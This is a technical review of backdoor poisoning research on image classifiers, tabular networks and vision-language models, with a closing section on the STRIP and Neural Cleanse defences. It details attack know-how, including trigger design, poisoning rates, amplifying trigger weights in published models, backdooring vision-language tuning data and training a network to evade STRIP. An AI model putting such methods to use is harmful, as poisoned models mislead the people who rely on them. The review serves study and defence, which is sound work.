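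### Is a matching trigger best for the attacker?

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined trigger intensity more systematically in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*. They defined intensity as how much the trigger changes the input, such as the opacity or size of a patch, or the degree of warping in an attack that warps the whole image. They covered seven attacks with 13 kinds of trigger on four image datasets. For each trigger, they trained a separate network at each intensity and tested every network at all the intensities.

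As with the blend ratios, a network trained on a faint trigger usually responds to a stronger one, but one trained on a strong trigger often fails to respond to a fainter one. For example, training with a square patch at an opacity of 0.4 on CIFAR-10 gave a success rate of 67.66% at the same opacity and 96.54% at full opacity. Lin and colleagues also measured the neurons involved in the backdoor and found that their activity differed more clearly from their activity on clean images when the test trigger was stronger. They report similar patterns in object detection and text classification.

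Making a trigger bigger at test time helps only if it still contains the pattern that the network learned. On CelebA, a set of larger face photographs, a big patch often failed to activate a backdoor that the network had learned from a small one. Lin and colleagues attribute this to too little overlap between the patches. A ring generalised worse across sizes than a fan-shaped flower, probably because a large ring misses most of the pixels that a small ring would cover.

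Lin and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to the common belief that the attacker should use the same trigger in training and at test time. That belief was less widespread than they suggest, since Chen and colleagues had already trained on images with faint glasses and tested on images with opaque ones in 2017.

Their own results also partly support matching the training trigger to the test trigger. For a fixed test trigger, the success rate rises and then falls as the training trigger gets stronger, peaking near the point where the two match. The peak can be very flat. When the test patch was fully opaque, networks trained on half-opaque patches reached a success rate of 99.75%, and networks trained on opaque patches reached 99.65%. Training on half-opaque patches therefore barely raises the attacker's success rate, but it makes the poisoned images less conspicuous.

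The case for mixing trigger opacities in training is stronger when the attacker doesn't know how the trigger will look at test time. Lin and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with half of the poisoned images at a high opacity and half at 0.1, and recorded the lowest success rate across all test opacities. For the best network trained at a single opacity, this rate was 10.61%. Mixing opacities of 0.7 and 0.1 raised it to 92.77%, and mixing 1.0 and 0.1 raised it to 66.98%. The abstract gives 92.77% as the result for 1.0 and 0.1, but the results table lists it under 0.7 and 0.1.

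The figure of 10.61% probably means complete failure, with images of the target class left in the count.

Patches with an opacity below 0.3 were too weak to create a backdoor on their own, yet patches at 0.1 helped surprisingly much in a mixture. Perhaps the strong patches teach the network to detect the trigger, and the faint ones then lower the level at which it responds. Either way, mixing works because the training triggers then cover the range of test triggers. This result is evidence against using one matched intensity, but it agrees with Chen and colleagues' explanation.

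An attacker may also weaken the test trigger to avoid detection. When the patch was fully opaque in training, lowering its test opacity from 1.0 to 0.7 reduced the attack's success rate from 99.65% to 91.62%. The same change lowered the score of the Scale-Up detector from 0.96 to 0.62, where 1 means it separates triggered inputs from clean ones perfectly and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Real signs, glasses and stickers

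The tests so far add the trigger digitally, so the experimenter controls exactly how it changes. With a physical trigger, the position, size, angle and lighting all vary at once.

In an early test, Gu and colleagues used the road-sign network, which they had trained on images with digitally pasted yellow squares. They photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign. This shows that a digital trigger can carry over to a real object, but one photograph is not enough to estimate how often that happens.

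Chen and colleagues went further by photographing five friends in black sunglasses and in red-framed reading glasses. They photographed each person in each pair from five angles, which gave 50 photographs. To test the attack on one person, they kept that person's photographs out of training. The poisoned samples were the 20 photographs of the other four people in the same glasses, plus up to 180 YouTube faces with a faint picture of the glasses added digitally. They found that the attack needed both kinds of sample.

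With the sunglasses, 40 poisoned samples were enough for a 100% success rate on two of the five people. For the other three, the rate stayed below 100% even with 200 samples. The attack was harder with the reading glasses, as it had been with the black frames in the digital tests. After 80 samples, its success rate was at least 20% for every person.

Each of these rates comes from five photographs, so 20% means one photograph. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker may need only one angle that works, and some photographs taken almost from the side did succeed. Their point is fair for a door that allows repeated attempts, but a lock that raised an alarm after two failures would be much safer against the reading glasses.

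When Chen and colleagues made the added glasses opaque in the training images, the attack succeeded more often and needed fewer samples. Poisoning only the last layer of the pretrained VGG-Face network gave broadly similar results, although they varied between people. For one person wearing the reading glasses, the attack's success rate reached 100% with 20 samples on VGG-Face but stayed below 100% with 200 on DeepID.

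Excluding the tested person from the poisoned photographs makes this a more realistic test of the burglar scenario than most. But both the face and the image of the glasses then differ from those in training, so either change could cause a failure. The trigger shift was also modest, because the poisoned photographs showed other people wearing the same real glasses, from a similar range of angles.

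Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, collected far more photographs: 3,205, of which 535 show no trigger object. Ten volunteers posed with and without seven objects, indoors and outdoors. Wenger and colleagues used the photographs to adapt three pretrained face-recognition networks to the ten volunteers. The table gives success rates when a quarter of the training images were poisoned, averaged over all ten possible targets.

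| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

White tape worked 81% of the time on DenseNet, although Wenger and colleagues write that every object except the earrings worked more than 90% of the time. Their success rates also appear to include photographs of the target person, since networks without a backdoor score 10%. This hardly affects the high rates, but counting only the other nine people would lower the 58% for earrings on ResNet50 to about 53%.

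The 85% for earrings on DenseNet is less impressive given that network's clean accuracy of only 63%. Wenger and colleagues attribute the problem to the earrings' position, because face-recognition networks depend mainly on features near the centre of the face and respond less to its edges. To work, a physical trigger therefore has to be in a place the network uses, however visible it is to a person.

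The poisoning rate of 25% is much higher than Chen and colleagues' rates because Wenger and colleagues had a small clean training set. They trained on 80% of the 535 clean photographs, or 428, so a 25% rate corresponds to about 143 poisoned photographs. Chen and colleagues used a similar number of poisoned samples among hundreds of thousands of images.

These high rates come from tests in which the trigger differed only slightly from the one in training. Wenger and colleagues picked the poisoned photographs at random and tested on the rest, so the same people wore the same objects in both sets. During training, they also flipped the photographs, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 10% of their width or height. They did this to poisoned photographs as well as clean ones, much as Li and colleagues did when they deliberately varied their trigger. This may help explain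 why position mattered so much less here than for the three-pixel square.

Results are mixed when training uses only digital triggers and the test uses physical ones:

- Li and colleagues printed CIFAR-10 images with the square on them and photographed the prints from near and far. The ordinary backdoored network gave every print its correct label, while the network trained on varied triggers gave every one the target label. The second network also succeeded on photographs of subjects unlike anything in CIFAR-10. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, repeat the near and far comparison. Neither paper gives a success rate, and the trigger was part of the print, so it could not slip or bend separately from the picture.
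- Lin and colleagues used stickers of different sizes and sheets of translucent pink plastic. The attacks could succeed when the physical trigger was larger or more opaque than the digital one in training, and failed when it was smaller or fainter. Success rates were lower than in the digital tests.
- Wenger and colleagues pasted pictures of their objects onto the training photographs and found that a person wearing the real object could activate the backdoor.

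These tests suggest that an attacker can prepare a physical attack digitally if the training images vary enough or the real trigger is stronger than the digital one. Chen and colleagues' result doesn't quite fit, because they needed real photographs even though the real glasses were more opaque than their faint digital ones. But real glasses seen from the side also have a different shape from the front view pasted onto the training faces, and greater opacity does not correct for that.

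### One training trigger and a family of test triggers

In all of these experiments, the test trigger is a recognisable variant of the training trigger. In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) ask whether a backdoor learned from a single trigger, which they call the anchor, can also respond to a family of triggers absent from training. Their attacker can poison a small share of the training set but doesn't know the victim's network or control its training.

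Let T_A add the anchor to an input, and let T_θ add another member of the family, identified by θ. At test time, the attacker draws θ from a distribution Q that excludes the anchor. Feng and colleagues then define two success rates:

anchor success = Pr[ f(T_A(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

family success = Pr[ f(T_θ(x)) = t | y ≠ t ],  with θ drawn from Q

The trigger generalization gap is anchor success minus family success, or zero if family success is higher. Family success is an average and can hide individual triggers that fail, so the variation in success within the family is also reported.

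The attacker uses a stand-in network to choose an anchor trigger and a set of variants that affect that network in a similar way. In the main test, on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training set poisoned, the attack success rate was 99.5% for the anchor trigger and 97.1% for the family of variants. Clean accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points.

Feng and colleagues repeated the test with all 75 combinations of five datasets, five networks and three poisoning rates. Family success was at least 90% in every combination. The largest gap, 5.4 points, occurred on photographs of house numbers at the lowest poisoning rate, 0.5%. The loss of clean accuracy was sometimes larger than in the main test, reaching 5.3 points.

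They explain the results with a margin argument that resembles the earlier example, except that it measures distances between internal representations, the lists of features from which the network computes its scores. Let γ be the target label's lead over its closest rival at the average representation of inputs with the anchor. Suppose no score can change by more than L when the representation moves by one unit. The target's score can then fall by at most L per unit while a rival's rises by at most L, so the lead shrinks by no more than 2L. The target label therefore wins everywhere within a distance of

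γ / (2L)

from that average. If the lead is 10 and L is 1, this distance is 5. A variant whose triggered inputs fall within it 95% of the time must succeed at least 95% of the time, even if it looks quite unlike the anchor.

The guarantee depends on conditions that an attacker cannot check. Training must make the target label score highest at the anchor's average representation, and the scores must change smoothly around that point. The victim's network must also respond to the variants much as the stand-in does. Feng and colleagues assume a limit on the difference between the two networks and acknowledge that it is not a universal guarantee. They also don't measure L in general, so the theorem explains how the attack could work but does not predict the 97.1%.

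A comparison of different families on CIFAR-10 tests the explanation more directly.

| Test triggers | Success |
|---|---|
| The anchor | 99.5% |
| Variants from the full method | 97.1% |
| Random variants, screened on the stand-in network | 93.5% |
| Random variants, unscreened | 75.0% |
| Variants outside the permitted range | 10.1% |

Screening raised the success rate of random variants by 18.5 points, which supports the claim that similar internal representations matter. But unscreened variants already worked three quarters of the time, so much of the success comes from staying within a limited range around the anchor. The 10.1% for the last group suggests that the count included images of the target class, which Feng and colleagues' definition excludes. If so, the 97.1% is too high by only about 0.3 points.

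Feng and colleagues also report that success rates fall more for most earlier attacks than for theirs when the attacks are tested on unseen families of triggers. They made all the measurements themselves, and the paper is only from July 2026, so the size of this advantage is less certain than the older findings that several groups have reproduced in some form.

This trigger shift differs from bad lighting or a crooked pair of glasses because the attacker chooses the family of triggers. If triggers across the family have a high success rate, the attacker can switch to another when a defender discovers the first. The backdoor does not respond to every unfamiliar pattern, however, since variants outside the permitted range failed.

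## When the data around the trigger changes

A burglar may wear the same glasses as in the poisoned photographs, but the rest of the picture may look nothing like the training data. This can happen in three ways. The model may meet new kinds of input after training, such as a stranger's face. The attacker may have made the poisoned samples from data unlike the victim's. Or the victim may retrain the backdoored model on other data, which changes the model as well as its inputs.

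### American signs and Swedish signs

Gu and colleagues tested retraining in 2017 with their American road-sign network. They imagined a user who downloads the network, checks its accuracy and uses transfer learning to adapt it to Swedish signs.

An attacker had several ways to get a backdoored network to such a user. For example, the Caffe Model Zoo, which Gu and colleagues called the most popular source of trained networks at the time, listed 39 models on a wiki page that anyone could have edited to link to a different file. The page gave a hash for each model so that users could check their download, but one of the hashes did not match its file.

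The American network sorted signs into three classes, and the Swedish data have five: information, mandatory, prohibitory, warning and other. The user keeps the convolutional layers, which extract features from the image, but replaces the last three layers, which turn those features into labels, and trains the new layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. Gu and colleagues did this with a backdoored network and a clean one, then measured the accuracy of both on Swedish signs with and without the trigger.

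| Swedish network made from | Clean signs | Triggered signs |
|---|---|---|
| The honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| The backdoored American network | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The trigger lowered accuracy by 13.3 points in the backdoored network and 2.5 points in the network without a backdoor, so the backdoor accounts for about 11 points of the loss. The backdoored network was more accurate on clean signs, so a user who compared the two on those signs would have picked it.

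However, the attacker can no longer choose the output, because the old labels are gone and so are the layers that connected the trigger to them. Gu and colleagues count an attack on an adapted network as successful if a triggered input gets a different label from the one a clean network would give. The attack therefore causes errors but has no target label. The Purdue group found much the same when they adapted their age-recognition network to recognise gender.

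The trigger detector survived the transfer to the Swedish network. Gu and colleagues found that the neurons that responded to the sticker in the American network also responded to it in the Swedish one. The formula for learning weights suggests why this does harm. A weight changes only when its feature is present in a training picture, and these neurons are almost inactive on clean Swedish signs, so training leaves the new weights from them close to their random starting values. When a sticker appears, the neurons become active and shift the scores arbitrarily through those weights.

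Accuracy on triggered signs was lower than on clean signs in all five categories. If the trigger had made the model assign most signs to one category, accuracy in that category should have risen, so there is no evidence that the backdoor acquired a new target by accident. Gu and colleagues did not report which wrong labels the signs received.

This attack was probably not all-to-one. The trigger neurons come from the American network that gives each triggered sign a random wrong label, and this seems to be the network that was retrained on Swedish signs. If so, retraining reduced the gap between clean and triggered accuracy from 85 points on American signs to 13 on Swedish ones. Retraining would also have removed an all-to-one network's target label, because the user replaces the same layers.

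Gu and colleagues then tried to strengthen the attack by multiplying the weights that feed the trigger neurons before the user downloads the network.

| Multiplier | Clean signs | Triggered signs | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 |

Clean accuracy falls too, presumably because the neurons respond slightly to ordinary signs and the multiplier enlarges that response. Raising the multiplier above 50 lowers clean accuracy further but barely strengthens the attack.

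The abstract of *BadNets* reports that the backdoor causes an average accuracy drop of 25% after retraining. That figure fits the network with a multiplier of 20, whose accuracy on triggered signs is 25.1 points below the honest network's. It does not describe the unamplified backdoor, so anyone who cites it as evidence that backdoors survive transfer learning should mention the amplification.

### Retraining with the same labels

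A target label can survive retraining if the new model uses the same labels. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, studied this in knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher". Leaving out a scaling factor, the basic version trains the student to minimise

(1 − α) × (error against the true labels) + α × (difference from the teacher's probabilities)

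The attacker publishes a backdoored teacher, and the victim uses it to train a student on their own clean images. The attack is all-to-one, with one faint pattern as the trigger. The pattern had little effect on a teacher without a backdoor, which gave the target label to only 4.89% of the CIFAR-10 images that carried the pattern.

Surprisingly, the backdoor reaches the student even though the trigger never appears in the student's training data. Wang and Zhao attribute this to slight changes that the backdoor makes to the teacher's probabilities even on clean images, which the student copies.

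In most of Wang and Zhao's tests, the attacker and the victim had different images from the same dataset. To test data shift, they moved from CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but adds downsized ImageNet photographs to the CIFAR-10 images. The backdoored teacher's clean accuracy fell from 87.17% on CIFAR-10 to 64.58% on CINIC-10, but the attack's success rate held or rose. With one distillation method, in which the student also learns how the teacher's outputs relate to one another, the rate rose from 98.53% to 99.57%.

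This result is expected from the margin example, since a teacher that does poorly on unfamiliar images gives their true labels a smaller lead. The test is still mild, because the classes are the same and some of the images come from the same source.

The victim's settings mattered far more than the change of dataset. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 99.49% of triggered images when α was 0.9, a setting that made the student rely mostly on the teacher. The success rate was 86.14% when α was 0.3 and 18.51% when it was 0.1. Relying more on the true labels and less on the teacher therefore made the victim much safer without reducing clean accuracy, which was 90.11% when α was 0.1 and 88.07% when it was 0.9.

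### Tables that drift

*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) includes both kinds of change, to the test inputs and to the training data, in a study of tables. Each row of a table describes one case, such as a person in a census, and the classifier predicts a label from the values in the columns. The attack is all-to-one, and its trigger adds a fixed amount to each column, the same for any row. It then limits the results to each column's normal range, so the trigger's effect varies a little from row to row.

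Tajalli and colleagues tested the attack under data shift on two datasets, census records with two income classes and forest plots with seven types of tree cover. They used two neural networks designed for tables, SAINT and TabNet, and poisoned 2% of the training rows.

For the first test, they left the trained networks unchanged and altered the test data. In each row, they replaced the values in a random quarter of the columns with random values from the permitted range.

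For the second, they imitated a sudden change in the data followed by retraining. They picked a quarter of the columns once and changed those columns in every test row and in a quarter of the training rows. In a column of categories, every value became the rarest category. In a column of numbers, each value x became

(x + aσ) × (1 + b)

where σ is the column's standard deviation and a and b are random numbers between 0.1 and 0.3. If σ is 10 and both random numbers are 0.2, a value of 40 becomes 42 × 1.2, or 50.4. They then retrained the networks on the changed data. The table shows attack success rates.

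| Data | Network | No shift | Altered test rows | Retrained on drifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | SAINT | 93.38% | 96.26% | 99.43% |
| Census | TabNet | 97.11% | 90.78% | 19.38% |
| Forest | SAINT | 99.97% | 91.61% | 91.5% |
| Forest | TabNet | 99.99% | 98.68% | 24.29% |

Altering the test rows lowered the attack's success rate in three of the four cases and raised it in one, but the rate never fell below 90%. Clean accuracy fell much more, from about 86% to about 69% on the census data and from 97% to 50% for SAINT on the forest data.

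The alterations are a crude model of real change, though, because changing columns independently can produce people who could not exist, such as a husband who has never married. Tajalli and colleagues do not say whether they added the trigger before or after altering a row. The high success rates suggest they added it afterwards, since altering a quarter of the columns would otherwise have overwritten part of the trigger.

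After retraining, the outcome depended almost entirely on the network. SAINT's backdoor became stronger on the census data and somewhat weaker on the forest data, while TabNet's mostly stopped working on both. Clean accuracy was between 84% and 93% in all four cases, so it did not reveal how differently the backdoors performed.

TabNet's 19.38% may even mean that the attack failed completely. The target class makes up 24% of the census data, so if Tajalli and colleagues included those rows in the count, a trigger with no effect would give a similar figure.

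Tajalli and colleagues conclude that practitioners can remove triggers over time by retraining as the data shift, but the SAINT results suggest that this is unreliable. It is also unclear what the retraining removed, because they do not say whether the poisoned rows stayed in the training set. Some probably did, since a network trained from scratch on clean rows would not learn to connect the trigger with the target. SAINT could hardly have reached 99.43% without poisoned rows, unless it started from the backdoored weights.

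The result might also depend on which columns drift. The census data have only 12 columns, so a quarter of them is three. If those three include columns that the trigger uses, the test would combine data shift with trigger shift. Repeating it with different columns would help to separate the two.

### An attacker with the wrong pictures

An attacker who prepares poisoned samples may have less data than the victim. Tajalli and colleagues also tested this case, giving the attacker a tenth of the data to design the trigger with. This made almost no difference on the large datasets. On the smallest, 11,162 records of a bank's marketing calls, it lowered the attack's success rate against TabNet from 88.22% to 52.44%.

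In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that changing the kind of data can weaken an attack more than reducing the amount. A vision-language model takes an image and a written instruction and returns text. Developers often train such a model further by instruction tuning, using examples that each contain an image, a question and the desired answer. In Liang and colleagues' setting, the attacker supplies the tuning data and poisons some of it, but does not know what images or questions users will later give the model.

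One study tested ten attacks on the model OpenFlamingo, mainly on captioning. All ten are all-to-one, because any triggered input is meant to produce "banana". Six put the trigger in the image and four in the question. Some are not input-agnostic, since they adapt the trigger to the image or rewrite the question.

To create data shift, Liang and colleagues made six altered versions of the tuning data. In two, an image generator redrew the pictures in an Expressionist or a Realist style. In two more, language models shortened or lengthened the questions, and in the last two they did the same to the answers. The test images were still ordinary photographs from two public collections, COCO and Flickr30K. Redrawing the pictures changed the data most and rewriting the answers changed them least, according to a statistical measure of how well the images and texts matched.

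When a tenth of the original tuning data was poisoned, all six image attacks had success rates above 76%, and the rates were similar whichever of the two photograph collections supplied the test images. Redrawing the tuning images had a large effect. The table gives success rates on COCO with 5% of the tuning data poisoned.

| Attack | Trigger | Tuned on Expressionist images | Tuned on Realist images |
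|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | One pattern mixed into the whole image | 99.20% | 98.42% |
| DualKey | A pattern optimised for the model under attack | 97.36% | 39.94% |
| LowFrequency | A change in the image's broad, smooth variations | 51.48% | 1.00% |
| InputAware | A different pattern for each image | 32.70% | 7.50% |
| BadNets | One small patch | 7.68% | 14.32% |
| WaNet | A slight warping of the image | 0.84% | 0.86% |

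Only Blended, which takes its method from Chen and colleagues' blended injection, remained effective in both styles. WaNet and BadNets failed in both. The model still wrote good captions for clean photographs, scoring about 83 on COCO for agreement with human captions, compared with about 87 after tuning on the original images.

The table does not show each attack's success rate before the shift, but this can be calculated from Liang and colleagues' generalisation score. The score is in effect the success rate with the shift divided by the rate without it, capped at 1. (Their printed formula subtracts the two rates in the wrong order, but their results fit this version.) DualKey's score with Realist images is 0.52, so its success rate without the shift must have been about 77%. The Realist images roughly halved that rate, while the Expressionist images raised it by about 20 percentage points.

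The failure of BadNets is the most instructive because its trigger is fully input-agnostic, with the same patch added to every image. The patch still failed on photographs when the training data contained it only on redrawn images. An attacker may therefore be able to add a trigger to any input without the model responding to it.

Liang and colleagues traced this to the tuning data, not the patch. When they mixed the redrawn images with original ones, BadNets still had a high success rate when 90% of the images were redrawn, although Realist images lowered it more than Expressionist ones. They conclude that the model had failed to separate the patch from the image's style. Truong and colleagues' networks may likewise have tied the trigger to the one class whose training images contained it.

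A larger test also suggests that varied tuning data helps the attack keep working when the data shifts. Liang and colleagues combined 350,000 tuning examples from several sources, some with deliberately shifted images and text. BadNets, Blended and LowFrequency all reached success rates of up to 97% with only 700 examples (0.2%) poisoned. Data shift may therefore weaken an attack less when the attacker contributes to a large, mixed collection than when the attacker builds a uniform dataset alone.

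The results also depend on the model. On Blip-2, BadNets had a generalisation score of 0.94 in one style and 0.01 in the other, but two of Liang and colleagues' tables disagree about which style got which score. Blended scored 0.98 or more on all three models they tried. Liang and colleagues also designed a variant of BadNets that raised its scores on OpenFlamingo from 0.13 and 0.18 to 0.81 and 0.77, still below Blended's.

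Shortening or lengthening the questions in the tuning data had a similar effect on the four attacks that put a trigger in the question. The attack that rewrites the question in another style was sensitive to the shift, presumably because the shift also changes how questions read. A trigger made of unusual symbols still worked well after the shift. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the symbols' rarity in ordinary questions, which makes them stand out whatever the surrounding text.

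### Why changed answers helped the attacker

When Liang and colleagues shortened or lengthened the answers in the tuning data, most attacks became more successful. InputAware gained noticeably from shorter answers, and DualKey and WaNet from longer ones. The exception, an attack that rewrites questions in another style, remained ineffective.

A shift in answers differs from the other shifts because answers are not part of the input. The test images and questions were as close to the tuning data as before, but the ordinary task the model learned alongside the backdoor had changed.

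To explain the gain, Liang and colleagues measured how well the model's output matched the image before and after the change in answers. For InputAware, DualKey and WaNet, the score fell more on clean images than on triggered ones. For the unsuccessful attack on questions, the opposite happened. They infer that the altered answers weakened the link between an image's content and its caption, so that content competed less with the trigger.

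As in the margin example, the push is the same but the margin is smaller. The evidence is only a correlation across four attacks, and Liang and colleagues did not weaken the link directly to test whether success would rise. But it agrees with the distillation and census results, where attacks also stayed as successful or became more so while the model got worse at its ordinary task. It also helps explain why redrawn images had the opposite effect on BadNets. There the model still captioned photographs well, so their real content competed strongly with the patch, and the patch had to work in a kind of picture where the model had never learned it.

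### Triggers tied to particular pictures

Some all-to-one attacks give every image a different trigger. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) call such attacks sample-specific in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*. In their version, a separate network called an encoder hides the same short text, such as the name of the target label, in every image as faint noise that depends on the image.

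They tested the attack on 200 classes of ImageNet photographs and on the faces of 100 celebrities, and trained the encoder on the victim's own clean images. An attacker who lacks those images has to train the encoder on others. After deployment, the encoder has to hide the text in whatever image the attacker wants to use, which may look unlike anything in either training set. A pair of glasses used as the trigger avoids both problems, because no network has to produce it.

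The poor results for InputAware do not show how an encoder-based attack would perform on outside images. Both attacks make a new pattern for each image, but the triggers in Li and colleagues' encoder-based attack all carry the same hidden text. If the classifier learns to detect traces of that text, it could also respond to them in unfamiliar pictures. If it instead learns the noise that the encoder typically adds to faces, a trigger added to a landscape may not set off the backdoor.

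Poisoning attacks depend most on one picture when they use no trigger and target a single existing photograph. In one common design, the attacker alters the poisoned images until the network's internal representation of them is very close to that of the chosen photograph. The attack covers that photograph and any others with similar representations. It weakens when someone photographs the same object again, because a new angle or new light changes the representation. These attacks are not all-to-one, and they have no trigger that the attacker can carry over to a new picture. A burglar who had used one to get an old photograph of himself recognised as the director could still fail in front of the camera. With a backdoor attack, he could wear the trigger glasses, which would appear in every new picture of him.

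But training conditions affect both kinds of attack. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) first repeated two single-image attacks in conditions close to those of the original papers, with success rates of 92% and 88%. When the victim also flipped and cropped the training images at random, a routine practice, the rates fell to 51% and 19%. The two backdoor attacks in the comparison started at 86% and 69%, and random flips and crops greatly reduced their success too. One of them fell to as low as 18% when the victim used ResNet-18, a standard network, instead of the older design its inventors had tested it on.

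## Defences that exploit a trigger that works on every input

A trigger that works in every picture also gives a defender a pattern to look for. An ordinary classifier's answer depends on what the picture shows, so a large enough change to the picture changes the answer. But in the office example, the network answers "director" whenever the purple sunglasses appear, whatever the face or background. A defender who has never seen the sunglasses can still look for this pattern, either in the photographs that reach the lock or in the network itself.

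### Adding other pictures to the input

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tests each input while the classifier is in use. The defender needs a small set of clean images and the network's probability for each label, but no knowledge of the trigger or the weights. STRIP makes N copies of the incoming image, blends a different, randomly chosen clean image into each, and runs them all through the network. Blending two faces should normally make the network's predictions uncertain, but if the incoming image contains the trigger, the network should keep returning the target label.

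STRIP measures the confusion as entropy. If the network gives label i the probability y_i on copy n, the entropy of that copy is

H_n = −Σ_i y_i log₂ y_i

and the input's score is the average over all copies:

H = (1/N) Σ_n H_n

Entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability, 1 when two labels have half each, and 3.32 when ten labels are equally likely. STRIP flags an input whose score is at or below a threshold. The table shows an invented example with four copies instead of the 100 that Gao and colleagues used in their main tests.

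| Photograph blended in | Accountant without sunglasses | Entropy | Accountant in sunglasses | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | Accountant 50%, receptionist 50% | 1.00 | Director 99%, accountant 1% | 0.08 |
| Driver | Driver 70%, accountant 30% | 0.88 | Director 99%, driver 1% | 0.08 |
| Cook | Accountant 90%, cook 10% | 0.47 | Director 98%, cook 2% | 0.14 |
| Programmer | Accountant 60%, programmer 40% | 0.97 | Director 99.9%, programmer 0.1% | 0.01 |
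| Average | | 0.83 | | 0.08 |

With a threshold of 0.28, STRIP would accept the first photograph and flag the second.

Gao and colleagues describe the score as the randomness of the predicted labels, but the formula measures how unsure the network is about each copy. If the network gave the four copies of a clean photograph four different labels, each with a probability of 99%, the score would be only 0.08 and STRIP would flag the photograph. Averaging the four sets of probabilities before computing the entropy would give about 2. The difference matters little if blending usually leaves the network unsure, as it did on CIFAR-10, where clean images scored about 1 on average. Clean MNIST digits scored only about 0.2, which leaves a smaller gap between the scores of clean and triggered inputs.

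To set the threshold, the defender scores some clean images, assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution, and chooses a false-alarm rate. In one CIFAR-10 test, the clean scores had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so accepting 1% false alarms gave a threshold of 0.28. The next table shows how many triggered inputs the defence missed at that rate in Gao and colleagues' tests, each of which used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images.

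| Data | Trigger | Threshold | Triggered inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Nine-pixel square | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST | Heart as large as the image | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pattern | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large pattern | 0.38 | 0% |
| German road signs | Small pattern | 0.081 | 0% |

They write that accepting 1% false alarms always keeps misses below 1%, but their own result for the square contradicts this. Accepting 3% false alarms brought misses down to 0.75%. Some misses are harmless, though. When they examined triggered CIFAR-10 images that had escaped detection in a smaller network, most had also failed to produce the target label.

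A false-alarm rate of 1% is harder to accept at a real door. If ten employees each pass the lock four times a day, STRIP wrongly stops one of them about every two and a half days, and in an office where break-in attempts are rare, nearly every alarm is false. The extra computing time is modest. On the road signs, ten copies were enough and added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6.

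Blending weakens both the trigger and the face, so STRIP applies a trigger shift and a data shift at once. It flags inputs whose label does not change. A trigger that barely works at full strength should be harder to detect, because it may stop working in the blended copies. Gao and colleagues found only slight evidence of this. With a trigger at 90% transparency, the attack still worked 99.93% of the time, and STRIP missed 0.10% of triggered images at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. They did not test a pattern as fragile as Chen and colleagues' faint random noise, which often failed when its blend ratio was halved.

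An attacker who knows about STRIP can train the network to give varied answers on triggered images blended with other images. In a test of this approach, the attack's success rate stayed at 99.95%, and the scores of clean and triggered images became similar. But the clean scores rose above 3, close to the maximum for ten labels, and no longer followed a normal distribution. A defender would see this when setting the threshold, before any triggered image arrived.

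### Searching for the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a defence by Wang and colleagues, examines the network before deployment. If the trigger is a white square of 16 pixels, changing those 16 pixels is enough to make the network assign any image the target label. For a label without a backdoor, a single change that works on every image usually has to be much larger, because it must outweigh whatever each image shows.

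The defender doesn't know which label is the target, so Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest such change for every label in turn. It describes a change by a pattern Δ, which holds the new colours, and a mask m, which says how strongly to apply them. At each pixel, the altered image is

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ

This is Chen and colleagues' blended accessory injection with a separate blend ratio for every pixel. For a label t, the search adjusts m and Δ to minimise

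loss(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images x. The first term is large when the network does not give the altered images the label t. In the second, |m| is the sum of the mask's values, so a change that covers more of the picture costs more. The procedure adjusts λ during the search so that over 99% of the clean images still end up at t. The search follows the network's gradients, for which the defender needs the weights.

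The search returns one size |m| for each label, and a statistical test then checks whether any of them is abnormally small. Let M be the median size, and let MAD be the median distance of the sizes from M. The anomaly index of a label is

| size − M | / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its size is below the median.

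Suppose the office network gives sizes of 12 for the director and 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 and 110 for the others. The median is 82.5 and the MAD is 12.5, so the director's index is 70.5 / 18.5, or 3.8. The next smallest size, 60, has an index of 1.2, so only the director is flagged.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and a clean version of each. They planted four of the backdoors themselves, each with a small white square as the trigger and one random target label. The other two backdoored networks came from the Purdue group. The most suspicious label had an anomaly index above 3 in every backdoored network and below 2 in every clean one.

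In the network that recognises 1,283 people from YouTube, the test also flagged 23 labels that the backdoor did not target. A threshold of 2 is low for a network with so many labels, because about 29 of them would fall that far below the median by chance if the sizes followed a normal distribution. The search took 5.2 hours on that network. A version that stopped early and concentrated on the most suspicious labels took 1.3 hours and wrongly flagged nine.

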